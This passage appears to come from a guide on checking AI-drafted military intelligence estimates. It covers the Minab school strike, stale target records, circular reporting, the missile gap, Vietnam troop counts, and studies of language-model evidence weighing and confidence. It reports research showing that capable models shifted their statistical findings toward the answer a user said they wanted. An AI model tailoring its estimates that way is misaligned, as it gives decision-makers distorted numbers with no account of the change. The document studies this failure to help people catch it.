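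In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had used old maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was spread thin.

The reported number of deaths in Minab depends on who counted. In March, Reuters (2026) quoted a figure for students only from Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), an Antiwar.com article, gives the Minab prosecutor's breakdown, the fullest from an Iranian official. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, spent months identifying the victims by name.

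| Who gave the figure | Children or students | All deaths | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador in Geneva, March | 150 | Not given | Reuters |
| Iranian officials, March | Most of the dead | At least 175 | Oman Observer |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 120 | 156 | DeCamp |
| Airwars, by July | 123 | 157 named, up to 168 | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media | 168 | 182 | Cohen |
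| US senators, July | About 120 | At least 175 | Office of Senator Schiff |

The prosecutor's count and Airwars' are the most detailed, and they nearly agree. The state media figure is doubtful because news outlets report it differently. The Associated Press gives 168 as state media's total for all the dead, but CNN gives it as the number of children killed, with another 14 adults. Someone probably misreported which group the 168 referred to.

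### AI's part in the strike

The first reports led many people to blame AI, because American forces were using it to select targets. Albergotti (2026) disagreed in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him they blamed the people who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and compile target lists. The compound was probably on a list that the US had built over decades, while AI was mostly helping with unknown or moving targets. He thought AI was unlikely to have made this error, because software could have compared old and new images, or an internet search could have found the school.

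The officials who briefed the New York Times in March also thought new technology was an unlikely cause and described the strike as a common human error. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise reported that a chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude had apparently not been decisive in choosing the target. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof blames the Pentagon in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). She compares Minab with earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one on misidentified people in 2021 that killed 10 civilians.

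According to DeCamp's summary of a later Bloomberg report, however, the Pentagon's internal inquiry found that overreliance on AI had contributed to the attack, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Bloomberg reported in October that the inquiry was almost complete but that officials planned to withhold it until after the elections of 3 November. The Decoder reports that Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting software, and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The officials in the Times report said instead that Claude doesn't create targets directly but helps to identify points of interest. Neither article establishes that Claude suggested the school.

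The October report deserves more weight than the articles from March because it describes the findings of a nearly finished inquiry. But it is a news account of an unpublished document, and "overreliance on AI" could mean, for example, that officers trusted what the software showed them or that they approved targets faster than anyone could check them. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Albergotti that reliance on machine outputs could short-circuit human review. That would also fit with human error, since people left the wrong label in the database and AI may have helped it pass through the remaining checks more quickly.

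Albergotti argued that people had failed to notice the change or failed to add it to the database. The 2019 note, which became public after he wrote, weakens part of his case because it shows that at least one analyst did notice. Software that compares images might have detected the change sooner, but its finding would still have had to reach the target database. The New Arab mentions that a separate surveillance tool did detect the changes, but those findings didn't reach the database either.

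The Minab record was an entry in a target database, not a capability estimate, and the public accounts don't describe a language model drafting it. But a drafting tool could easily repeat this kind of error. Suppose an analyst had connected one to the database in January 2026 and asked what stood on that block in Minab. The drafting tool would have found the military label and might have written "The compound is a Revolutionary Guard naval facility", with an accurate citation. The sentence would have passed a fidelity check. The 2019 note would have been in another tool that the search didn't cover, and the alert about old data might have appeared only on the platform's screen.

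A checker should therefore ask which databases the search leaves out, even if permissions aren't the reason, and should read the original record for warnings missing from the draft. For the 7th Brigade, the checker should ask whether anyone has left a comment about its launchers in an imagery tool or a local spreadsheet. The checker is worse off than the Minab planners in one respect, because business directories don't list an enemy's missile launchers. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti, and the school also had a website.

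### How quickly a record goes out of date

The checker can make a rough estimate of how likely it is that a record has changed. Suppose that facts of a certain kind change at a steady rate of 10 percent a year. Over a very short time *dt*, measured in years, the chance of a change is 0.1 × *dt*, and the chance of no change is 1 − 0.1 × *dt*. Multiplying these small chances of no change together over *t* years gives e^(−0.1t). The chance that the fact has changed at least once is then

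1 − e^(−0.1t).

For record A, *t* is 6, so the chance is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45 percent. The chance is 11 percent for agent report B, at 14 months, 4 percent for image C, at five months, and just under 10 percent for D, at 12 months. At this rate, half of such records would have changed after about seven years.

The 10 percent figure is only an illustration. The result for A also holds only if someone did a recount at the last review. If nobody did, and the count was already two years old at that point, *t* is 8 and the chance rises to 55 percent.

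The formula covers only changes since the observation, not errors in the original count, so the 4 percent for C isn't the chance that the brigade has some number other than 16 launchers. The formula also doesn't use the newer evidence. C shows eight fewer launchers than A, so unless there is good reason to think the other eight were hidden, the checker should put the chance that A is out of date well above 45 percent.

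Facts also change at different rates. A garrison may stay in the same place for decades. The number of launchers changes when the brigade receives new equipment or gives some up, while the number in working order can change with every breakdown and repair. The table applies four invented rates to the three sources. A rate of 200 percent means an average of two changes a year.

| Rate of change a year | A (6 years) | B (14 months) | C (5 months) |
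|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent, such as a garrison's location | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| 10 percent, such as the number of launchers | 45% | 11% | 4% |
| 50 percent, such as the name of a commander | 95% | 44% | 19% |
| 200 percent, such as the number of working launchers | Over 99% | 90% | 57% |

One report can therefore be recent enough for one claim and too old for another. If B had given an exact number of working launchers, that number would almost certainly be out of date by now. B instead uses the word "most", which may still be accurate, because two or three breakdowns could change the number without making "most" untrue.

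Even a low rate of change can cause serious harm when the list is long. If one building in 100 changes its use each year, about 49 of every 1,000 five-year-old records are out of date.

War makes almost everything change faster, because units lose equipment, receive replacements, and disperse to avoid attack. Suppose war broke out three months ago and the number of launchers has since been changing at 200 percent a year instead of 10. The checker adds up the rate over each period, which for C gives two months at 0.1 and three months at 2, or about 0.52. The chance of a change is then 1 − e^(−0.52), or about 40 percent, compared with 4 percent at the peacetime rate. For A it rises from 45 to 66 percent. C was much safer than A by this measure before the war, but now the checker can't rely on either without a new look at the brigade.

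Instead of guessing its own rates, an office could measure them by checking a random sample of records against new evidence and counting how many had changed. If 36 of 200 records had changed in the two years since the last real check, the yearly rate would be −ln(1 − 0.18) / 2, or about 10 percent. The sample has to be random because analysts tend to review the records they already suspect. Each check also has to use new evidence. An office that counted the later reviews of the Minab building as checks would have concluded that nothing there had changed.

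In the meantime, the drafter can at least copy the dates from the source summary statement into the sentence that gives the count, because a commander may read only that sentence.

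## When the source cannot be obtained or several reports share one origin

If nobody on the checking side can obtain a report, the checker can't date it or compare the draft with it. A partner country's intelligence service may refuse to hand it over. An agent may have died, or an office may have destroyed its files. Sometimes no report ever existed, because no person or sensor observed the thing in question.

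The brigade example has two of these problems. The partner service sent D as a short finished report saying that most of the 7th Brigade's launchers work, but it won't release the agent reporting behind it. Also, nobody has ever counted how many of the launchers work. A partner may relent if a commander asks, and new collection can sometimes fill a gap, but until then the checker needs a substitute.

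### What can stand in for a missing report

An independent count is usually the best substitute. It might come from satellite imagery, or from open sources such as company records and soldiers' social media posts. The person counting shouldn't know the figure under test, because an image analyst who has read "24" in the file may keep looking until they find 24. A count covers only the places somebody looked at and the things a sensor can detect, so image C can't establish how many launchers work.

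Another substitute is a bound, the most or the least the enemy could have. Factory capacity limits how many launchers a country can have built, and unit structure limits how many a brigade should hold. If brigades of this type have three battalions with eight launchers each, full strength is 24, and the 16 in image C would fit two battalions in garrison and one elsewhere. The collection staff can use that to decide where to look next, but nobody has seen a third battalion, and the brigade might equally have lost eight launchers.

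If neither method gives an answer, the estimate should state explicitly what nobody knows, how thoroughly anyone has looked, and which figures the evidence can't rule out. Drafters tend to leave this out because it makes the estimate look weaker. American analysts faced this choice in 1961, when they had to count Soviet missiles they had never seen deployed.

### The missile gap

Around 1960 many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States. US intelligence agencies had no direct evidence of the production rate and couldn't positively identify any operational launch site, according to their joint estimate of August 1960, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, which the State Department has published. They reasoned instead from Soviet strategy and manufacturing habits,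 and sketched three possible programmes that would give 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963.

The agencies' 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 also differed. The table shows these forecasts, as listed in the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the two estimates that followed.

| Agency | Forecast in 1960 for mid-1961 | Estimate of June 1961 | Estimate of September 1961 |
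|---|---|---|---|
| CIA (main text in 1961) | 150 launchers | 50–100 | 10–25 |
| State Department | Between 150 and 200 | 75–125, possibly 200 | No dissent |
| Army and Navy | 50 | "A few" | No dissent |
| Air Force | 200 | At least 120 | About 50 |

The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) has a long annex on how the analysts reached their numbers. They judged that most of about 100 suspected areas probably had no ICBM sites, and kept about a dozen under study, none of them confirmed. They estimated that Plesetsk and Polyarnyy Ural were both operational missile sites because activity at the two places provided "mutual cross-confirmation". This was weak reasoning, because one mistaken idea of what a missile site looked like could have produced both identifications. In September, Plesetsk was among five confirmed or possible complexes, but Polyarnyy Ural was not.

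The analysts then estimated that one large factory could build 10 to 15 missiles a month at its peak, which would have left 125 to 200 for operational use by mid-1961. At their assumed ratio of three missiles to two launchers, that was enough for roughly 80 to 130 launchers. The calculation showed only that a large force was possible. The analysts hadn't identified the factory, couldn't exclude a second one, and believed that the Soviet Union was building fewer missiles than it could.

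Unit structure was just as uncertain. By analogy with shorter-range Soviet missiles, the analysts thought four or six launchers per site most likely, but up to 12 feasible. The main text's estimate and the Air Force's both assumed 10 to 15 operational sites. Dividing each launcher total by the number of sites gives roughly five to seven launchers per site for the main text and at least eight for the Air Force. Much of their disagreement could therefore have come from different assumptions about the number of launchers per site, which nobody had observed.

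The Army and Navy had the same evidence and came closest to the later figure. They argued that American intelligence would have detected any large building programme because the missile weighed at least 450,000 pounds and depended on railways. The Army had warned in 1960 that dismissing such negative evidence led to overestimates. The Air Force instead attributed the lack of sightings to Soviet secrecy and poor coverage.

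A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence the more ground it covered. If a search covers half the likely territory and the sites are scattered at random, it will miss a single site half the time but miss all of ten sites less than once in a thousand. In June the agencies had only partial coverage, and large areas could have held undetected sites. The State Department's intelligence director therefore wanted the estimate to include the largest force the evidence allowed, which he put at 200 launchers. Without that figure, he argued, policymakers couldn't tell whether the agencies had ruled out a much larger force or merely thought it less likely. His argument for stating a maximum was sound, even though his own "probable" range was too high.

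New evidence then lowered the estimates. Successful flights of the Corona photographic satellites from the summer of 1961 gave details of Soviet sites, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, also reported trouble with the missile programme, but doubts about his reliability limited the immediate effect of his reports. On 6 September, Charles Cabell, the CIA's acting director, told the White House that 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high" (*Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, 1961). The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the estimate of 21 September, cut the figure to between 10 and 25. By then the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be.

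Few people could see the photographs. *Proyecto Corona*, an online copy of a declassified collection, lists memos from October 1960 that proposed more "billets", or authorised places, for people using the satellite material. The September estimate went out in a restricted edition, with a brief summary to follow in a broader estimate planned for December. An official without access could have checked every step of the June reasoning that summer and still approved a range whose lowest figure was twice the highest in the September estimate.

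The agencies had firmly identified about 50 sites for medium-range missiles, with about 200 launch pads, but the new satellite information didn't establish whether individual sites were fully operational. Image C doesn't establish this for the 7th Brigade either.

### What to count in Vietnam

Better evidence could settle the question of the missile gap, but more sources would not have settled the 1967 dispute between the CIA and the American military command in Vietnam, because they disagreed about whom to count as the enemy. That January, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained about contradictory order-of-battle statistics. Representatives of the commands and agencies then met to agree on definitions and methods, but the disagreement continued.

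According to a declassified CIA paper on the dispute, the command counted combat forces, their support forces and armed guerrillas. The CIA accepted this as a definition of the combat threat, but wanted the estimate to cover the whole insurgency, including part-time village militia known as self-defence forces. In a cable of August 1967, General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, wrote that including the militia would give a total of 420,000 to 431,000, whereas the command had been giving the press a figure of about 299,000. He doubted that the militia belonged in an estimate of military strength, and worried that reporters would take the higher total to mean that the enemy had grown.

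The command largely got its way. In Special National Intelligence Estimate 14.3-67, issued that November, the agencies put enemy military forces at 223,000 to 248,000, made up of 118,000 regular troops, 35,000 to 40,000 support troops and 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas. They listed political organisers separately and left the militia out of the total.

Even if both sides had read every captured document and agreed on the exact number of militia, the command could still have excluded them as poorly armed part-timers, and the CIA could have included them because they helped the insurgency to fight. Each total would be right under its own definition. A commander planning a battle might need the smaller number, while an official judging how long the war could last might need the larger.

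Analysts also had little hard data on the militia. According to the CIA paper, an estimate usually gives much higher figures than an order of battle because it includes judgments about forces for which hard data is missing. There were also accusations of bad faith. The historian Edwin Moïse lists a 1975 *Harper's* article by Sam Adams, a former CIA analyst, who accused military intelligence in particular of deliberately underestimating the enemy.

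When two figures conflict, the checker can ask whether the analysts who produced them would still disagree after accepting all the same reports. If so, the draft needs a definition more than another source. For the 7th Brigade, one office might count launchers in storage and another only those issued to crews. "Working" could mean that a launcher can drive or that it can fire. A language model can easily hide such a disagreement. Given the two Vietnam totals, it might write "300,000 to 430,000", presenting a difference in definition as uncertainty about a single number.

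### How one source turns into several

Two reports that agree can also mislead a checker. In circular reporting, several reports seem independent but come from one original source. It can happen without anyone lying:

1. An agent tells two intelligence services the same thing, or one service passes his account to another.
2. Each service disguises him to protect him. One calls him "a military officer", the other "a person with access to the garrison".
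3. Analysts who receive both reports see two sources in agreement, and write that the information is corroborated.
4. Summaries, briefings and database entries repeat the claim, and later analysts find it there too.

Disguising an agent's identity to protect him therefore also hides when several reports come from him. A CIA review of its prewar work on Iraq found several cases in which analysts thought multiple sources had confirmed weapons data that had come from only one, according to OODA Loop. The agency's director, George Tenet, then ended the practice of withholding details about agents from the analysts who had to evaluate their information. Counting each of Curveball's many reports as a separate source would likewise have made it seem that several people had confirmed one man's claims.

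Retrieval software can add to the problem. Five retellings of one claim will match a request about equally well, so they can fill the model's input and push out the one passage that contradicts them. If the model then writes "multiple reports indicate", the phrase is literally accurate, and a fidelity check that only confirms the reports exist will pass it.

In the brigade example, the checker asks B's owner whether B and D come from the same agent. The answer doesn't name the agent, but a "yes" is still sensitive because it reveals that two services have his information. The owner consults the partner service and confirms that they do come from the same agent.

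### What a repeated source is worth

The checker can calculate the effect of this answer with likelihood ratios. A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The checker updates the odds on the claim by multiplying them by this ratio.

Suppose the odds that most of the launchers work start out even, at 1 to 1, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 3. Two independent reports give

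1 × 3 × 3 = 9, or odds of 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90 percent.

If D only repeats what the agent said in B, it would agree with B whether or not he was right. Its ratio is then 1, and the result is

1 × 3 × 1 = 3, or odds of 3 to 1, which is 75 percent.

The chance that the claim is wrong rises from 10 to 25 percent. The error grows quickly as a model counts more retellings. If it wrongly treated five documents from this agent as independent, it would put the odds that the claim is true at 243 to 1, or more than 99 percent.

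B and D are two months apart, so the agent may have gone back and looked again. A second look adds some information, because it could correct a mistake in the first, but it doesn't help if he is lying or misunderstands what he sees. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, model this kind of partial dependence with a correlation between one report being right and the other being right. If each report is right three times out of four, which gives the likelihood ratio of 3, and the correlation is *c*, the odds after two agreeing reports are

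(0.75² + 0.1875*c*) / (0.25² + 0.1875*c*).

The top line is the chance that both reports are right, and the bottom line is the chance that both are wrong. The 0.1875 is 0.75 × 0.25.

| Correlation between the reports | Odds that most launchers work | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 5.2 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.6 | 3.9 to 1 | 79% |
| 1 (a pure repeat) | 3 to 1 | 75% |

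The checker has no evidence that the agent looked again, so 75 percent is the sensible figure to use. Its accuracy depends on the assumed ratio of 3, which nobody has measured for this agent. Image C doesn't change the figure, because it independently supports the claim that 16 launchers were present but doesn't show whether they work. If someone reads in a draft that imagery "corroborates" the agent and multiplies by 3 again, the odds go back to 9 to 1 without any new evidence about working launchers.

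### Whether language models notice a shared origin

Several studies from late 2026 tested how models handle repeated evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) gave models false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented news outlets. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6 percent of the claims when it saw one report and 71 percent when it saw three identical copies from different outlets. For phi4, another fairly small model, acceptance rose from 21 to 90 percent. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62 percent, so the different names had a large effect. B and D likewise carry the names of two different services.

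A note saying that all the copies came from one wire story had little effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, had the note, it accepted no claims, true or false. It seems to have treated the note as a warning against each claim, when it should have counted the copies as one report.

A model may also correctly identify which reports share an origin and still count them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical papers, where one clinical trial often leads to several publications. In three cases, GPT-5.5 picked out the paper from an independent trial in all ten attempts. When asked in separate sessions to weigh the evidence, it counted a second paper from the original trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts for each case. In two further cases, telling GPT-5.5 to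 group the papers by trial cut this error from four attempts in five to none, and it still gave credit to the independent trial. Two smaller models kept making the error every time. The number of cases is small, and repeated attempts at the same case mainly measure how consistent a model is.

The strongest models do much better with full information. Shao and colleagues told models how reliable each report was, which reports shared a source and how strongly they were correlated. Across 2,976 test problems, Claude Opus 5.5 gave almost exactly the correct probability in all but two, and GPT-6.1 Sol in all but one. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three fully dependent reports nearly as much weight as three independent ones.

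When the researchers replaced the exact correlation and related figures with a verbal description of the dependence, the two strong models matched the full-information answer in only 319 and 435 of 998 problems. Nobody could expect exact matches without the exact figures, but the drop suggests that these models are limited mainly by missing information about the sources rather than by the arithmetic. In intelligence work, compartmentation often hides that information.

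Instructing the model to count each source once is correct for pure repeats, but it discards evidence when the same source has made several partly independent observations. In the tests by Shao and colleagues, this instruction made the two strongest models less accurate whenever the reports weren't complete repeats. It would be better to tell a capable model which reports share a source and whether that source made new observations.

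Software that compares wording can't reliably provide this information. Metales and colleagues' text-matching program linked 92 percent of lightly edited copies to their originals, but none of the copies that language models had reworded. A program that compared names, numbers and other details identified 81 to 91 percent of ordinary machine rewrites, but only 17 percent of articles that journalists had written from a shared source. B and D resemble the journalists' articles because each service wrote up the agent's information in its own way. Agencies could give every agent a code number that reveals nothing about him but lets software detect a match. But two services would have to share the codes, and a partner may refuse.

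Using several models as checkers doesn't solve the problem either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that AI agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool may provide much less independent information than one would expect from the number of their messages. If three models read B and D and all report that two sources agree, the checker still has only one original source.

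The checker can now replace the draft's claim about working launchers with a statement that includes the gap, subject to approval from the owners of B and D:

> Two reports, 12 and 14 months old, say that most of the brigade's launchers work. Both come from the same source, so we count them as one. Imagery from five months ago shows 16 launchers but not whether they work. We have no count of working launchers.

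## Judging the draft's statement of confidence

The brigade draft ends with "We have high confidence in this judgment." The checker has already removed the figure of 18 to 20 working launchers and found that the total of 24 comes from a count at least six years old, so this sentence must change. Replacing it takes care, because "confidence" in intelligence writing differs from both the everyday meaning and what a language model reports when someone asks how sure it is.

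### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable the analyst thinks a judgment is, while a confidence level describes how well founded the judgment is. Suppose a coin has come up heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50 percent. For a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed, the best answer is also 50 percent. Then each coin comes up heads three times in a row. Under a standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of another head is

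(heads + 1) / (tosses + 2).

This gives 504/1005, still about 50 percent, for the first coin and 4/5, or 80 percent, for the second. Both likelihoods started the same, but an analyst would have had high confidence in the first and low confidence in the second. A commander who reads "low confidence" should likewise expect that one new report could change the estimate a good deal.

ODNI sets seven bands of likelihood in ICD 203, with two alternative terms for each. The British government has a similar scale, called the probability yardstick.

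| American terms | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
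| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The American and British scales mostly agree, but a 40 percent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British scale also has gaps between its bands, so it has no term for a 78 percent chance. If D uses the British scale, a model that copies D's wording exactly into an American estimate could change its meaning.

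The choice of word can also depend on how the sources are counted. Treating B and D as independent gave a 90 percent chance that most of the launchers work, which is "very likely", but counting their shared agent once lowered it to 75 percent, which is "likely".

Readers who don't have the scale in front of them supply their own numbers. In 1951 American agencies called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on that estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind. Their answers ran from 20 to 80 percent, he wrote in a 1964 essay.

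A language model has learned from text that uses words like "likely" in many different ways, so "likely" in its draft may not mean 55 to 80 percent. An office can test this by giving the model problems with known odds, such as drawing a red ball from an urn where 70 of the 100 balls are red, and checking which words it uses.

ODNI also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The brigade draft complies with that rule only because it contains no likelihood. It states that the brigade "has" 24 launchers, and doesn't make clear whether "this judgment" means the total, the number in working order or both.

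### How the levels came to lack a definition

ICD 203 attaches percentages to likelihood but doesn't define low, moderate or high confidence. Analysts may base confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the number and quality of the sources, and on their understanding of the topic. The directive doesn't specify how much of each they need for "high" confidence.

ODNI (2024) released a National Intelligence University paper, with information up to April 2019, that traces how this came about. In the 1950s analysts used "confidence" to describe margins of error around numbers such as Soviet production. In 1976 DIA tried giving each judgment a percentage for its probability and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the source material. This was close to the modern idea, but DIA dropped the experiment. Despite its name, a committee's 1984 "Confidence Level Table" matched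 likelihood words to percentages. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq, which expressed high confidence in a biological weapons programme, used confidence levels without explaining them.

After that failure, Congress required in 2004 that agencies properly express uncertainty or confidence in their judgments. The 2007 version of ICD 203 told analysts to state a confidence level and explain its basis, but it didn't define the levels. Most agencies used the same three levels but applied different criteria. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions a judgment needed, how hard the question was, or whether the enemy might be deceiving them.

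These differences could lead two agencies to give the same fact about the 7th Brigade different confidence labels. An agency that looks mainly at sources might have high confidence that 16 launchers stood in the garrison on the day of image C, because the image is sharp. An agency that also allows for deception might have only moderate confidence, because some of the 16 could be decoys.

Senior readers complained about the confusion, and in 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director at ODNI, issued guidance to keep the two scales separate. The 2015 directive adopted his guidance, but the university's paper found that the disagreement continued. It also found that most products appeared to default to "moderate", and it set out four options: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or do nothing. ODNI's public directive still has no definitions.

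The paper points out that likelihood and confidence can't be fully independent, because both depend on the same evidence. In its example, which uses two invented countries, "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" is followed by a statement of low confidence. This makes no sense, since nobody can be nearly certain on weak grounds. A checker can spot such a mismatch between likelihood and confidence without opening the sources. For most other pairings, the reader learns more from the reasons given after "because" than from the confidence label.

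### Where the model's "high confidence" comes from

The brigade draft gives no reasons for its high confidence. The model may have copied the phrase from a source. An earlier estimate might have expressed high confidence in the brigade's location, and the model could have attached the phrase to the number of launchers. The checker can search the retrieval log for the phrase.

The phrase could also be a matter of style that the model has learned. Published intelligence judgments often use "we assess" and "we have high confidence", so a model that imitates them will tend to produce both phrases, whatever the evidence. An office that runs its own system can test for this by making two copies of record A that differ only in review date, one dated last month and the other 20 years ago, and generating ten drafts from each. In the example, the log contains no confidence level, and "high confidence"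 appears in nearly every draft from both copies. The phrase therefore isn't a response to the age of the source, and the checker strikes it out.

A third possibility is that the wording reflects the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. Such estimates can be informative. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions, one of which was dropped because its answer was disputed. The paper compared three signals: a score the model gave with its answer, a score it gave when asked afterwards whether the answer was true, and the share of three further attempts that produced the same answer.

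The table shows how often a right answer received a higher score than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score given with the answer | 96% | 94% |
| Score given afterwards | 92% | 96% |
| Agreement among repeated attempts | 77% | 79% |

Agreement across repeated attempts did worst because a model often repeats its own mistakes. Four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight came back in all three further attempts. A checker who generates the brigade estimate four times and gets "24" each time therefore has little evidence that the figure is right.

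The wording of the question also affected the scores. When Meyer and colleagues asked for confidence in the same answers in two other ways, scores changed by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points. That change alone moved between 4 and 9 percent of the answers across an 80 percent threshold. If an office sent only low-scoring claims to a checker, the wording of the prompt would therefore affect which claims were checked.

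With only eight or nine errors per model, one more mistake could shift these figures noticeably. The trivia questions were also easy for both models, which answered more than 90 percent correctly. On cyber threat reports, by contrast, Qian's models typically reported over 80 percent confidence in items that were seldom right. Meyer and colleagues also excluded facts that change over time, which make up nearly all of an order of battle.

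### Why a calibrated score is not a confidence level

Even if a later model were perfectly calibrated, so that 90 percent of the claims it scored at 90 percent were true, its score would still give only the likelihood that a claim is true. A confidence level has to describe how good the grounds for the claim are.

Calibration is also an average, and it can hide a group of badly sourced claims. Imagine 1,000 claims that the model scores at 90 percent. Of these, 800 rest on independent sources, and 95 percent of them are true. The other 200 rest on a single agent whom two services have disguised as two people, and only 70 percent of those are true. The total is

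800 × 0.95 + 200 × 0.70 = 760 + 140 = 900 true claims.

The model is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but any one of the 200 has a 30 percent chance of being wrong instead of 10. Nothing in the text the model received distinguishes the two groups. They differ in who the agent is, how he knows what he reports and whether anyone has tested him. The owners of the reporting often keep that information out of every document the model can search.

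An agency could give the model this information, and a strong model would probably use it well. But somebody has to collect it first, which is most of the work of setting a confidence level. An agency would also struggle to show that its model is calibrated on enemy forces, because it would need a large set of past claims that it now knows to be true or false.

### Requests that contain the wanted answer

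A model's estimate can also shift when the request reveals which answer the user wants. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested this with hospital price data they had generated themselves, so they knew the right answer. Some of the 50 simulated hospitals had merged, and the mergers raised prices by about 4.2 percent on average by the end of the period. The researchers gave the data to fourteen models with one of three requests. The neutral request was to determine whether hospitals raise prices after merging. The other two began "I want to show that", followed by a claim that prices rose or that they didn't.

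Across 2,160 responses, including a repeat with shops in place of hospitals, the models that were most accurate under the neutral request tended to shift their answers the most. When the user wanted to show no rise, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported a much smaller effect from the same data, though the pattern was stronger in some models than in others. Allen and Peterson suggest that more capable models shift more because they can find more defensible ways to analyse the data and are better at working out what the user wants.

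Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful analyst could respond to "I want to show" by presenting the findings kindly while leaving the estimate alone. One could also read the phrase as a request for advocacy, which the models followed. The distinction hardly matters to a commander, who in either case gets a changed number with no explanation of the change. A more serious limit is that the task was statistical and had a single correct answer, whereas judging an enemy brigade from four conflicting sources is a less clearly defined problem. Newer models have also replaced the four that shifted most.

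Military requests often show which answer the planner wants. A planner who has already chosen a route past the 7th Brigade might ask for "an assessment supporting the southern route". The checker should read the request in the log before reading the draft, and can have the office run it again in three versions, one worded neutrally, one suggesting that the planner hopes the brigade is strong and one suggesting that the planner hopes it is weak. If the estimated range for the number of launchers changes while the sources stay the same, the planner's wording has influenced the estimate.

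### A low-confidence report on Iran

Readers can still misunderstand an estimate with a correct confidence label once it leaves the office. On 22 June 2025 American aircraft and missiles struck Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's enrichment facilities. The next day DIA issued a classified early assessment, and somebody leaked its contents.

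CNN broke the story on 24 June. *Early US intel assessment suggests strikes on Iran did not destroy nuclear sites* (Bertrand, Lillis and Cohen, 2025) reported that the strikes had probably set the programme back by only months. The early version of the article warned that the analysis was continuing and could change, but it didn't mention a confidence level. Neither did the Associated Press's *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran's nuclear program* (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025). It isn't publicly known whether the journalists' sources had mentioned one.

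The "low confidence" label reached the public as a rebuttal. In a later version of CNN's article, Bertrand and colleagues quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calling the report preliminary and "low confidence". CBS News reported that a senior DIA official used the same words, so Hegseth didn't invent the label. At a briefing on 26 June, transcribed in Iran Watch's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman Gen. Dan Caine* (2025), Hegseth listed further caveats from the report. It had gaps, it depended on several "linchpin" assumptions, other agencies hadn't coordinated on it, and the necessary data would take weeks to gather.

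These were all fair reasons for caution, and the first news stories would have been better with them included. But they don't show that the finding was wrong. Former officials told Fox News that low confidence is common in an assessment made within a day, and that it means policymakers should look for more information. When there is little evidence, the damage could be greater or smaller than the report estimated. The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong", a much stronger claim than low confidence can support.

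Hegseth contrasted the report with a statement from CIA director John Ratcliffe, who cited a "historically reliable" source for the judgment that several key facilities would take years to rebuild. That was relevant new evidence, but the statement as Hegseth read it out gave no confidence level. Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative*, which is critical of the administration, argued that the two findings might both be right, because rebuilding the plants could take years but Iran might not need all of them to make a bomb.

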